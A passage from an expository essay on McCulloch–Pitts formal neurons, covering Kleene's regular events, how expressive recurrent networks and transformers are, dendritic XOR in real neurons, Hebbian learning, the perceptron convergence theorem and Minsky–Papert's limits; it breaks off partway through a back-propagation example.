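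Kleene asked which events a net can represent. By an event he meant any property of the input's history, such as "p has fired an odd number of times". A net represents the event if a certain neuron fires, after a fixed delay, exactly when the history has that property. He began with patterns that occupy a fixed number of ticks and combined them in three ways:

- either of two events occurs
- one event occurs immediately after another
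- an event occurs any number of times in a row, including none, after another event

He called events built in this way "regular", and the odd-number event is one of his examples. In modern notation it is 0\*1(0\*10\*1)\*0\*, where 1 is a tick with a pulse, 0 is a tick without one, and an asterisk means "repeated any number of times, including none". The expression describes one pulse followed by any number of pairs of pulses, with silence of any length before, between and after them. Programmers still search text with "regular expressions" like this one.

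Kleene proved that a suitably started net can represent any regular event. His construction has a step for each of the three operations. For "either", he merged the output neurons of two nets. For "immediately after", he used the output of the first event's net as an extra, required input to the second event's net. For repetition, the only operation that requires a loop, he fed a net's output back to its own extra input, so that each occurrence of the event prepares the net for another.

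He also proved the converse, that any event a machine can represent is regular, for a wider class of machines he named finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed, finite number of internal states, and its present state and input determine the next state. Formal neurons are a special case in which every part has two states. For the proof, Kleene examined the routes from one state to another. A route that returns several times to state A can be split at each visit to A. The stretches between visits pass only through the remaining states, which reduces the problem to a smaller set of states, and the returns to A are expressed by repetition. Applying the same step to the remaining states eventually reduces every set of routes to the three operations.

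Together the two theorems show that nets of formal neurons can do exactly what finite automata can do. If a machine has parts with ten states each, or neurons whose synapses change permanently after use, some fixed net of two-state units can respond to the same events. This result covers the equivalences that McCulloch and Pitts had proved one at a time for different assumptions about the neuron.

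Computer scientists began to study the finite automaton in its own right. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, credited both the nerve nets of 1943 and Kleene's work. They thought a model with a finite number of states was closer to a physical machine than one with an unlimited tape, and they doubted that the extra power of Turing machines often mattered in practice.

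Kleene noted that a Turing machine is not a finite automaton, because nothing fixes in advance how much tape it will use. But he suggested thinking of it as a finite automaton that stores information in its surroundings and fetches it later. A person doing long division on paper fits this description well.

### The "psychological justification" of computability

McCulloch and Pitts thought their result about nets with a tape gave a "psychological justification" for Turing's definition of computability. They held that if an organism can compute a number, the number is computable by Turing's definition, and vice versa. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that this definition covers anything a person could calculate by following rules. It is not a theorem, because "what a person could do by following rules" is not a mathematical notion.

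McCulloch and Pitts's argument needs three steps: a net with a tape can compute only what a Turing machine can, brains have the same computational limits as nets, and people who calculate have the same limits as their brains. The first step is mathematics, but the second assumes most of what the argument is supposed to establish. They had given their neurons two states, equal time steps and a definite rule, and a Turing machine can easily imitate any such finite system. The result therefore follows from how they idealized the neuron. Someone who suspected that brains can do something Turing machines can't would reject the idealization, and nothing in the 1943 paper would change their mind.

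The converse also has a gap, because an organism can compute every computable number only if it has unlimited paper, unlimited time and no lapses of attention.

Turing had a better argument, which did not depend on neurons. He considered a person calculating with pencil and paper, who can tell apart only finitely many symbols and needs only finitely many states of mind, and he broke the work into steps simple enough for a machine. The formal neuron adds only a possible mechanism for such a person's brain. Piccinini finds it ironic that later writers cited McCulloch and Pitts's theory as evidence that the brain is a computing mechanism, since the two had simplified the neuron so that logic and Turing machines could describe it. Some also began to read the Church–Turing thesis as a claim about everything a brain can do, although Turing's argument concerns only calculation by rule.

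### Recurrent networks and transformers

The counting argument also applies to present-day artificial networks, whose units hold numbers instead of either firing or staying silent. A recurrent network (one with loops) with N units that store b bits each has at most 2^(bN) states, so it is still a finite automaton, however large. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1992 that recurrent networks can match Turing machines, but their proof allows numbers of unlimited precision, so a single number can hold a whole tape in its digits.

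Transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, have no loops within a single pass through the network. A transformer takes in a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the text. Each pass produces one new token, which the computer adds to the text before running the network again.

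*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits. If the precision of a transformer's numbers grows slowly with the length of the text, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that loop-free circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate is active when more than half of its inputs are, so it is a formal neuron with its threshold set just above half the number of its inputs. TC⁰ therefore consists of the problems that shallow, loop-free nets of formal neurons can solve.

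In one respect, a transformer's single pass is weaker than the looped nets of 1943. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), transformers with a fixed number of layers are, under realistic assumptions, less powerful than finite automata. A net with loops takes one step for every input symbol, so a longer input gets more steps, while a transformer has to handle the whole input in the same few layers. To find out whether a number of pulses is odd, a circuit can count them all at once, but some other tasks appear to have no such shortcut.

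Writing out intermediate steps, or chain of thought, removes this restriction. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text acts somewhat like a tape that the network can add to but not erase. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the number of steps may grow as a polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* adds that even a small increase in the permitted number of steps makes more problems solvable.

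Transformers can replace some written steps with repeated passes through the same block of layers. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a way to do this and cites a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that such looped transformers can recognise every regular event without writing anything, if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input's length. That many repetitions are enough because each input symbol changes an automaton's state in a known way, and neighbouring changes can be combined in pairs. Each round of pairing halves the number of changes, so a thousand symbols need only about ten rounds.

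These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) shows how transformers with small extensions could efficiently imitate an idealized computer, but explicitly leaves open whether training would find such a solution. Experiments suggest that writing out steps helps in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 result in which a model with six billion weights solved 20.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems using intermediate steps, and 5.2 per cent when trained to answer without them. That model was weak by current standards, and the drop alone does not show that a limit on computation caused it.

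The strongest theorems also assume more than any single working model has. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine if its context window, the text it can take in at once, grows with the amount of tape the computation uses. Real models have a fixed window, and *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single transformer of finite precision cannot match Turing machines, even with chain of thought.

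Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that what a real system can compute therefore depends on what happens when its context window fills up. Some programs replace the older text with a short summary. Everything kept from the past must then fit into a fixed space, so the system has only a fixed amount of working memory, as a finite automaton does. Another method treats the text as a queue. The model reads from the front, adds a token at the back and drops one from the front, which gives it working memory in proportion to the length of the input. If the system can also write to and read from outside storage, it can match a Turing machine, much as the 1943 net could once it had a tape. Cui and colleagues warn that this can be trivial, because if the surrounding software can run any Python program, the combined system is as powerful as a Turing machine whatever the transformer contributes.

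## Simple units compared with real nerve cells

The theorems about nets hold for formal neurons whatever real neurons are like. Applying them to brains also requires the five physical assumptions made in 1943. The first four concern the single cell and its signals, and the fifth, that the wiring is fixed, concerns learning. McCulloch and Pitts put every synapse on a cell body and left out dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Physiologists have since learned a great deal about dendrites.

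### The first four assumptions today

The all-or-none law has held up well for the impulse a neuron sends down its axon. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, passed increasingly strong currents into the bodies of human neurons and found that the height of the impulse hardly changed. Other signals in the cell vary in size. An input too weak to fire the neuron still shifts its voltage a little, and dendrites produce local spikes whose height can depend on the strength of the stimulus.

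The second assumption is that a cell fires when a fixed number of its synapses are excited, regardless of the cell's earlier activity or where the synapses are on it. McCulloch and Pitts knew that earlier activity does matter. In their review of the physiology, they describe how a neuron cannot fire just after an impulse, then recovers, sometimes becomes more excitable than normal, and then becomes less excitable than normal before it settles.

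The assumption that a synapse's position doesn't matter is also false. Voltage fades as it spreads along a dendrite. In Gidon's cells, a steady voltage fell to about 37 per cent of its size with every 195 micrometres it travelled towards the cell body. At that rate less than 5 per cent is left after 600 micrometres, and many synapses on these cells are further away than that. Neighbouring synapses also affect one another. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, stress the role of NMDA receptors, channels at excitatory synapses that pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited. Ten active synapses on one branch can therefore have a different effect from ten scattered over the cell.

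The third assumption, that only synaptic delay matters, looks doubtful even on 1943 figures. An impulse travelling at one metre per second takes a millisecond to cover a millimetre, about twice the synaptic delay that McCulloch and Pitts gave. A net with short time steps can still represent different delays on different paths by treating a slow path as a chain of relays. Delays that change from one occasion to the next are harder to represent. In 11 of Gidon's cells, an impulse followed a spike in the dendrite by 22 to 117 milliseconds, and most dendrites that produced such late impulses also produced immediate ones.

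Contrary to the fourth assumption, inhibition in real cells is usually partial. An inhibitory synapse holds the voltage down by an amount that depends on its strength and location, and enough excitation can often overcome it.

### Replacing one assumption with another

McCulloch and Pitts called two assumptions equivalent if, for every net under either assumption, some net under the other can do the same thing, perhaps after a longer delay. In Theorem IV, they state that absolute inhibition is equivalent in this sense to relative inhibition, in which each active inhibiting synapse raises the threshold by one.

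Take the unit x from earlier, with exciting inputs a, b and c and a threshold of two, but let the inhibiting input d only raise the threshold to three. Three units with absolute inhibition can replace it:

- P receives a, b and c, has a threshold of two, and is silent whenever d was active.
- Q receives a, b and c, has a threshold of three, and has no inhibiting input.
- R fires if P or Q fired a tick earlier.

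| Exciting inputs active at t | d active at t | x at t+1 | P at t+1 | Q at t+1 | R at t+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | no | fires | fires | silent | fires |
| two | yes | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| three | no | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| three | yes | fires | silent | fires | fires |

With fewer than two exciting inputs, none of the neurons fire. R produces the same output as x, one time step later. The opposite replacement is easier, because a neuron with enough inhibiting synapses on the cell can stop it from firing, whatever its other inputs.

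This method needs one unit for every group of inhibiting inputs that might be active together, so a cell with ten inhibiting inputs could need 1,024 units and an OR unit to join them. A net that first counts the active inhibitors needs at most 22 units, plus a relay for each exciting input, but takes one more tick. The theorem establishes only that some net exists.

Theorem V covers extinction, the 1943 paper's term for the rise in a neuron's threshold after it fires. For example, a neuron might need two extra inputs one tick after firing and one extra input two ticks after. A formal neuron with relative inhibition behaves the same way if it has two inhibiting synapses on itself and excites a relay that has one inhibiting synapse on the first neuron. Longer chains of relays reproduce longer after-effects, and Theorem IV then allows absolute inhibition to replace the relative inhibition.

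Theorem VI covers facilitation, in which earlier activity makes a neuron easier to fire, and temporal summation, in which a neuron adds up impulses that arrive at different times. Relays can delay the earlier impulses so that they arrive with the later ones. The cold-sensation neuron in the net for the heat illusion works this way.

McCulloch and Pitts used this theorem to defend a claim about physiology that has turned out to be wrong. They believed that a single neuron could not add up impulses much more than a quarter of a millisecond apart, and that the slower summation seen in nervous tissue came from the arrangement of the net. But as Beniaguev and colleagues point out, slow NMDA currents let one cell combine inputs over tens of milliseconds. The theorem is still true, but it shows only that a net could produce slow summation without slow cells, not that brains do it that way.

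McCulloch and Pitts replaced changing thresholds and learning with formal equivalents, but wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thought that facilitation and extinction came from continuous changes in threshold, linked to electrical and chemical conditions in the cell. So they believed that real neurons contain graded processes, and claimed only that these make no difference to what nets can compute.

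### XOR in a single cell

Neither a single formal neuron nor a single weighted unit can compute XOR. A real neuron that could would differ from these units in kind, not just by being slightly noisier. Gidon and colleagues looked for such differences in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They recorded from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, with one electrode on each neuron's cell body and another on one of its dendrites.

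Current injected into the dendrite often set off spikes that began there. A drug that blocks sodium channels left these spikes intact in four cells, while cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, abolished them in five. Unexpectedly, the spikes were highest when the current just reached threshold, and on average they fell to about 37 per cent of that height when the current was 39 per cent above threshold. One cell fired when its dendrite received 260 or 275 picoamperes, but not when the current was weaker or stronger. When the current went into the cell body instead, more current produced more impulses, as expected from textbook accounts.

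To see what such a dendrite could compute, Gidon and colleagues built a computer model of the cell with two groups of 25 excitatory synapses on the same stretch of dendrite. Either group alone set off a full spike. Both together exceeded the input strength that produces the largest spike, so the spike shrank and the dendrite computed XOR. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses restored the spike. Inhibition could not have this effect in the 1943 model, where neither a veto nor a raised threshold can make a formal neuron fire when it would otherwise have stayed silent.

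The paper's abstract overstates the result. The recordings from living tissue show the unusual response to current, but the two input groups existed only in the model. The dendritic spikes never triggered an impulse in 20 of 37 cells, and stronger dendritic current reduced firing in 4 of the 12 cells where the group could check for this effect. In the group's scheme, the dendrite computes XOR while the cell body computes OR. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, repeats this scheme and concludes that these human cells have some of the abilities of a multilayer network, which the corresponding rat cells lack. The proposal is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown a living neuron that fires for either of two inputs alone and stays silent when it receives both.

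In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) tested whether the XOR effect would persist under more natural input and reach the cell body. They simulated three human neurons of different shapes and let each synapse fire at random times. Either input group alone made the cell fire, but both together held the voltage so high that neither the dendrite nor the cell body could produce separate spikes. When they repeated three versions of the simulation with new random timings, the full XOR pattern appeared in 18 to 20 of every 20 runs.

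The effect disappeared when all the synapses in a group were active at the same instant, because the voltage then dropped back too soon. This complicates any direct comparison with the formal neuron, which responds only to inputs that arrive in the same tick. Li and colleagues also took their calcium spike from Gidon's model, where the equation already makes the current shrink as the voltage rises. Their simulations therefore show what Gidon's recordings would imply but do not independently confirm them. Li and colleagues say the full effect still needs to be tested in living cells.

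Other simulations go further than XOR. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) cites detailed models of pyramidal cells that, with well-chosen synapse strengths and positions, did reasonably well at telling whether an odd number of ten inputs was active (ten-bit parity). It repeats the warning that these are results about models.

### How many simple units make one cell

Another way to measure the gap is to ask how large a network of simple units must be to imitate one neuron. The idea predates current deep networks. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal cell's output takes at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Such early studies tried to match only the average firing rate.

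Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to predict single impulses to the millisecond. They fed random input to a simulated neuron, recorded when it fired, and trained artificial networks to predict the firing from the same input. They started with an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away, and fires at a threshold. It had 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit between the input and the output was enough to predict its impulses. This network scored 0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of moments with and without an impulse.

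Even this one unit had an advantage over a formal neuron, because its input covered the previous 80 milliseconds. Giving a formal neuron the same input, with ticks of one millisecond, would require 79 relays for each of the 100 synapses, or 7,900 in all.

They then turned to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat's cortex, with its full branching shape and its NMDA receptors. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, whatever their size. A network of seven layers with 128 units each, built to handle sequences in time, scored 0.991. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the required depth at five to eight layers. It also reports that one hidden layer was enough once the NMDA receptors were removed from the simulation, so most of the difficulty came from that one type of channel.

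*In the Spotlight*, from the authors' own research centre at the Hebrew University (ELSC), translates the result into 600 to 900 simple "point neurons" for one cortical cell. Such figures are not a property of the neuron, though people often repeat them as if they were. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that four layers already did nearly as well as seven. It also counts 9.2 million adjustable weights in the seven-layer network, so its units are much richer than those of 1943. Failing to train a smaller network does not prove that no smaller network could do the job, and two layers of formal neurons can realize any finite table of inputs and outputs, given enough neurons. The experiment does establish that imitating this simulated cell efficiently takes far more than one unit. ELSC acknowledges that how much of this capacity a living brain uses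 is unknown.

### When ones and zeros are enough

The equivalence theorems and the single-cell evidence are compatible. A net of simple units can imitate a complicated cell, at least if a finite number of distinct states is enough to describe what the cell does, but the cell then corresponds to several units instead of one. In Dehghani's reading of the 1943 model, equivalent nets realize the same causal relation, and individual cells need not match individual formal neurons.

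One can test whether a description with one binary value per cell leaves out too much by comparing two physical states of a nervous system in which exactly the same cells are firing. If the same input can lead to different patterns of firing at the next tick, the description omits something that affects what happens, so it is not closed. Formal nets pass this test of closure by definition, because their present firing and input determine their next state.

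An invented cell shows how a real one might not fit the binary description. Each input impulse adds 10 units of voltage, and half of the voltage remains one tick later. At 15 units the cell fires and its voltage returns to zero. Suppose one such cell has received nothing for a long time and is at 0, while another has just received a single impulse and is at 10. Both count as "not firing" in the binary description. If each receives an impulse at the next tick, the first goes to 10 and stays silent, while the second goes to 5 + 10 = 15 and fires.

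A slightly richer description repairs the failure. Write u for the input and x for the cell. With this particular leak, the cell fires exactly when

x(t+1) = u(t) AND u(t−1) AND NOT x(t)

If no impulse arrived at the last tick, the leftover voltage is always too small to help the cell fire, and a cell that has just fired has no leftover voltage. So a formal neuron with one relay and an inhibiting connection to itself reproduces this graded cell exactly, without extra delay. This takes one more binary value than there are cells. A cell that leaks more slowly would generally need more, since older impulses would still affect whether it fires.

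Experiments must determine how many extra values a real neuron needs, and the answer will depend on how precisely one wants to predict its firing. The answer also affects what a specification of the net must include. A list of which cells connect to which, with a threshold for each, does not show whether two synapses are on the same branch or on different ones. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* describes an artificial network whose units have several parts, each combining its own group of inputs. Shuffling the contacts among the parts made the network perform worse, although the numbers of contacts and parts stayed the same. If real neurons are at all like this, a full specification must include where each synapse is on the cell and what the dendrite does with its input.

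### Why physiologists ignored the theory

Physiologists showed little interest in the paper even before these later findings. In a passage that Piccinini quotes, Lettvin recalled his surprise that the theory did not excite neurobiologists, since he thought their field had no theory. He said the whole field "ignored the structure, the message, and the form" of the theory, and the people it inspired went on to found artificial intelligence. Piccinini agrees that neurophysiologists largely ignored the paper.

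Piccinini argues that physiologists took little interest in the theory because it gave them nothing to do. It made no testable predictions, explained no observed behaviour of nerve cells, and was far from anything they could try in the laboratory. McCulloch and Pitts made no direct use of it in their own later experiments. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and von Neumann did take it up, but they had trained more in mathematics or engineering than in physiology.

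The theorems partly explain the lack of predictions. If many different nets can produce any given pattern of behaviour that one can specify in finite terms, then hardly any observation of behaviour could count against the theory. A useful test would have required a claim about a particular net in a particular animal, and in 1943 nobody knew the wiring well enough to make one.

Defenders of the theory reply that it was an idealization and that McCulloch and Pitts never hid this. Lettvin wrote that McCulloch knew the calculus "was not even a caricature of any existing nervous process". McCulloch explained in a letter that they had left out the irregular behaviour of neurons on purpose, because it would lead to a theory of error and they wanted a theory of knowledge. As a psychiatrist, he said, he was perhaps more interested in the irregular behaviour. Rashevsky had defended such simplification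 by pointing out that physicists began by treating gas molecules as elastic billiard balls. Cowan makes the claim most carefully, crediting the paper with establishing the validity of making formal models of brain mechanisms, "if not their veridicality".

The comparison with gases only partly justifies the formal neuron. The billiard-ball model was justified because it predicted pressures that people could measure, while the formal neuron made no such predictions about nerve cells. The idealization is an entirely fair answer to someone who doubts that simple on-off parts could do anything resembling thought, since that answer requires only a possible mechanism. It is a much weaker defence of the claim that a net in the 1943 sense describes what is in anyone's head.

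*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) gives better support for idealizing neurons. It accepts that neurons have many complications, from ion channels to branching dendrites, but hypothesizes that few of them limit the methods a brain could use to solve its problems, once we assume that the brain is a network of neurons. The evidence is that models with very little biological detail have sometimes explained well what single neurons respond to. The paper concedes that this is unlikely to hold everywhere. Unlike the equivalence theorems, the hypothesis could be shown to be false, because researchers can check for each brain circuit whether a model without dendrites predicts the recordings as well as a model with them.

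## From fixed nets to nets that learn

McCulloch and Pitts's fifth assumption in 1943 was that the structure of a net does not change. They knew that this is false of the nervous system, but they kept the assumption because, under their Theorem VII, loops can replace alterable synapses.

### A connection that forms without forming

McCulloch and Pitts supposed that learning creates new synapses, or lowers a threshold locally, which has the same effect. In their example, neuron b can always fire neuron c, but neuron a can fire c only after a and b have fired together at least once.

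One might think of b as the taste of food, a as the sound of a bell and c as the start of salivation. A fixed net behaves this way if it has one extra unit, M, to remember the pairing. M and c both have a threshold of two. M receives one connection from a, one from b and two from itself. Neuron c receives two from b, one from a and one from M. This gives:

M(t) = [a(t−1) AND b(t−1)] OR M(t−1)

c(t) = b(t−1) OR [a(t−1) AND M(t−1)]

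Suppose the bell sounds at ticks 0, 2 and 4, and food arrives only at tick 2:

| Tick | a (bell) | b (food) | M (memory) | c (salivation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first bell has no effect, but the bell at tick 4 fires c at tick 5 without food. The connection from a to c was there from the start, but it was too weak to fire c without input from M. Someone who could see only a, b and c would conclude that the connection had formed at tick 2.

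Each alterable connection needs its own memory unit, and the designer must include every connection that might form. Ten such connections give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible learned states. Kleene's later theorem extends the result to synapses with any finite number of strengths. In practice, a digital computer that trains an artificial network stores the changing weights as bits while its circuits stay fixed. One common kind of memory cell holds each bit in a feedback loop.

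### Why this is not a theory of learning

Even if animals stored lasting memories in loops, the theorem would be an inadequate theory of learning because it takes the rule of change as given. The designer of the bell net decided in advance that neuron a might need to fire c, and that one pairing with b should be enough. Even if the bell and the food coincided only once, by accident, the net would respond to the bell forever.

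The theorem shows that a fixed net can represent a learned state, but not how a net could find a useful one. Five inputs have 32 patterns, so there are 2³², or more than four billion, possible tables that assign an output of 0 or 1 to each pattern. With an extra input that is always active, some net exists for every such table. The 1943 paper does not explain how a net could arrive at the right table from a few examples.

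At about this time, according to Piccinini, Pitts wrote a mathematical theory of how much each trial contributes to learning, but it related stimuli to responses and did not mention neurons. In the closing pages of the 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts discuss changes to a net only as a source of trouble, writing that tinnitus, hallucinations, delusions and confusion follow if the net is altered.

### Hebb's rule

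The Canadian psychologist Hebb (1949) put changes in connections at the centre of his book *The Organization of Behavior*. Brown (2026) records in *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó* that Hebb began writing the book while studying emotion in chimpanzees at a research centre in Florida. Hebb thought the mathematical work by Rashevsky, Pitts and McCulloch had great potential, but said that so far it had had to "simplify the psychological problem almost out of existence".

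Hebb also started from loops, which the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó had described in the brain. He thought that activity circulating in a loop could explain brief memories, such as a string of digits held in mind for a few seconds. Such a memory is unstable, because the cells in the loop become temporarily harder to excite and outside events can interrupt the activity. Permanent memory therefore seemed to require a change in structure, but growth takes time, and people sometimes permanently remember something that happened only once. Hebb proposed that the loop keeps the memory going until the slower structural change has taken place.

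He then stated the rule that now bears his name. If cell A repeatedly or persistently helps to fire cell B, some growth or chemical change in one or both cells makes A more effective at firing B. Hebb guessed that A's axon grows larger contacts on B. He admitted that he had no direct evidence for this, and said the rest of his theory needed only the general rule. Later modellers usually write it as:

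change in weight = η × activity of A × activity of B

Here η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 each time both cells are active.

Hebb used the rule to explain how cells could come to work together. Suppose that the same sight excites cells A and B in the visual cortex, and that A also excites C, a cell in a neighbouring area that happens to connect back to B. Each time the sight recurs, the connections from A to C and from C to B grow stronger, until activity in A helps to fire B. Hebb called a larger group formed this way a cell assembly, and proposed that thinking consists of assemblies becoming active in turn.

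In both Hebb's rule and the bell net, cells become linked because they were active together. Hebb's change is gradual and does not depend on continuing activity, which makes it a much better account of lasting memory. But his rule ignores whether the response was useful, so it strengthens harmful habits as readily as good ones. As he stated it, the rule also never weakens a connection.

### The perceptron

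Frank Rosenblatt, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, broke openly with the 1943 approach in *The Perceptron* (1958). He listed McCulloch and Pitts among those whose brain models were merely "logical contrivances for performing particular algorithms". Such models needed precise wiring and exact timing, and he did not believe that refining them would ever explain biological intelligence. He had a different complaint about Hebb, who he said had never produced a model from which anyone could predict behaviour.

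Rosenblatt's model, the perceptron, had three kinds of unit. Points on an artificial retina responded to light and sent signals to association units through random connections, some exciting and some inhibiting. An association unit fired if the sum of its signals reached its threshold, much like a formal neuron with subtractive inhibition. The association units drove response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only the strength of the association units' output changed with experience. In the simplest version, a unit's output grew stronger whenever it was active. In another version it could also grow weaker, so an experimenter could reward right answers and punish wrong ones. His group simulated this version on an IBM computer, and in the late 1950s he built a machine, the Mark I Perceptron. It had 512 association units, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*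 (2026).

Rosenblatt claimed that he could predict learning curves from six measurable quantities, such as the number of association units, their threshold and how many connections each received. This bears on the 1943 claim about psychology. Rosenblatt assumed that the wiring is largely random at birth and differs between individuals, so a theory that needed the full specification of each net would have to be worked out again for every animal. His statistical theory, which didn't need that specification, could predict how fast a typical perceptron learns to tell two classes of picture apart, but not which pictures a particular perceptron would get wrong.

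### Learning from mistakes

The rule that textbooks now call perceptron learning came slightly later than the 1958 paper, as Dehghani points out. It changes the weights only when the unit makes a mistake:

- If the unit stayed silent but should have fired, add 1 to the weight of every active input and lower the threshold by 1.
- If the unit fired but should have stayed silent, subtract 1 from the weight of every active input and raise the threshold by 1.

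Suppose a unit with inputs a and b has to learn OR. Both weights are 0, the threshold is 1, and only b is active. The total is 0, below the threshold, so the unit stays silent although it should fire. The rule raises b's weight from 0 to 1 and lowers the threshold from 1 to 0. The next time only b is active, the total is 1 and the unit fires.

This correction also does some damage. With a threshold of 0, the unit fires even when neither input is active, and another correction has to repair that. If the unit starts with both weights and the threshold at 0, and goes through the four cases in the order 00, 01, 10, 11 again and again, it makes five mistakes in all:

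| Mistake | Inputs a, b | Should it fire? | Weights afterwards | Threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | no | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | yes | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | no | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | yes | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | no | 1, 1 | 1 |

The unit now has the weights and threshold of the OR gate that McCulloch and Pitts would have designed by hand.

It is not obvious that the corrections must ever stop, since each can undo an earlier one. The convergence theorem guarantees that they do, on one condition: some choice of weights and threshold must classify all the examples correctly. In other words, the examples must be linearly separable. Novikoff, in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states the result with a limit on the number of mistakes:

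number of mistakes ≤ (R/γ)²

In the formula, the negative of the threshold is the weight of an input that is always active, and each example is a point in space. R is the greatest distance of any example from the origin. γ is the distance from the nearest example to the dividing surface, for a set of weights that classify every example correctly.

The proof compares two rates of growth. Let w be the list of weights, starting at zero. Every correction moves w at least γ further in the direction of the weights that work, so after T mistakes it has moved at least Tγ in that direction. A correction happens only when w points the wrong way for the current example, so it adds at most R² to the square of w's length. After T mistakes, the length of w is at most R√T. Since w cannot extend further in any direction than its length, Tγ ≤ R√T, and so T ≤ R²/γ². For OR, R² is 3 and the largest possible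 γ is 1/3, so the unit can make at most 27 mistakes, compared with the five it made in the table.

XOR does not meet the condition, because no single weighted unit can compute it. A unit trained on XOR with this rule never stops making mistakes.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt himself wrote in 1958 that a perceptron could learn to name a colour if the stimulus was on the left and a shape if it was on the right, but had great difficulty with instructions such as "Name the object left of the square", which depend on a relation between two objects.

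In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert turned such observations into theorems. A perceptron can compute the XOR of a and b if one of its association units happens to fire exactly when both are active. The response unit gives a and b weights of 1, gives that association unit a weight of −2, and uses a threshold of 1. The learning rule would find suitable weights. People often summarise the book as a proof that perceptrons cannot compute XOR, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* says this of the Mark I's architecture, but that claim leaves out the association units. So the important question is what the fixed association units can detect.

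Minsky and Papert's more powerful results concern perceptrons whose association units each receive input from only part of the retina. One result is about parity, or whether an odd number of inputs is active. Suppose there are n inputs and each association unit receives at most m of them. For inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, AND is ab and OR is a + b − ab. Similarly, any association unit's output is a polynomial of degree at most m. The response unit's total is a weighted sum of these outputs, so it also has degree at most m.

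We can now average this total over all reorderings of the inputs. Reordering does not change whether the number of active inputs is odd, so if the perceptron is always right, the average is on the correct side of the threshold too. The average depends only on k, the number of active inputs, and is a polynomial in k of degree at most m. To be right for every k from 0 to n, it must be below the threshold at 0, reach it at 1, drop below it at 2, and so on, which means crossing a fixed level n times. A polynomial of degree m can do so at most m times, so m must equal n, and at least one association unit must receive input from the entire retina.

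*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) mentions connectivity as another of the book's examples. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, a perceptron needs association units that take input from more and more points as the retina grows. The same paper credits the book with abruptly ending the optimism about perceptrons, although early experiments with the machines had also been somewhat disappointing.

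None of this contradicts the theorems of 1943, since a net with enough units in two layers can compute parity. The difficulty was training the first layer. To change a unit's weights, the perceptron rule needs that unit's correct output, and a training example gives this only for the final unit, not for the hidden units between it and the input. Rosenblatt and two colleagues had analysed perceptrons with four layers by 1962, but according to an editor's note to Kesten, in *Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons*, several readers found the proof of convergence incomplete.

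### Back-propagation

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on back-propagation, the method that made training hidden units practical. The method had forerunners, but their paper made it widely known. Back-propagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error at the output, then changes every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

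The units must be graded for this to work. In place of 0 or 1, a unit passes on a number between them, for example:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The output is 0.5 when the total is zero, approaches 1 as the total becomes strongly positive, and approaches 0 as it becomes strongly negative. The slope of this curve equals output × (1 − output).

An example network has one input, two hidden units h₁ and h₂, and one output unit. The input is 1 and both of its weights are 0, so h₁ and h₂ both output 0.5. The output unit multiplies h₁'s output by 3 and h₂'s by −1, adds the results, and subtracts a threshold of 1. The total is 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the network outputs 0.5. The desired output is 1.

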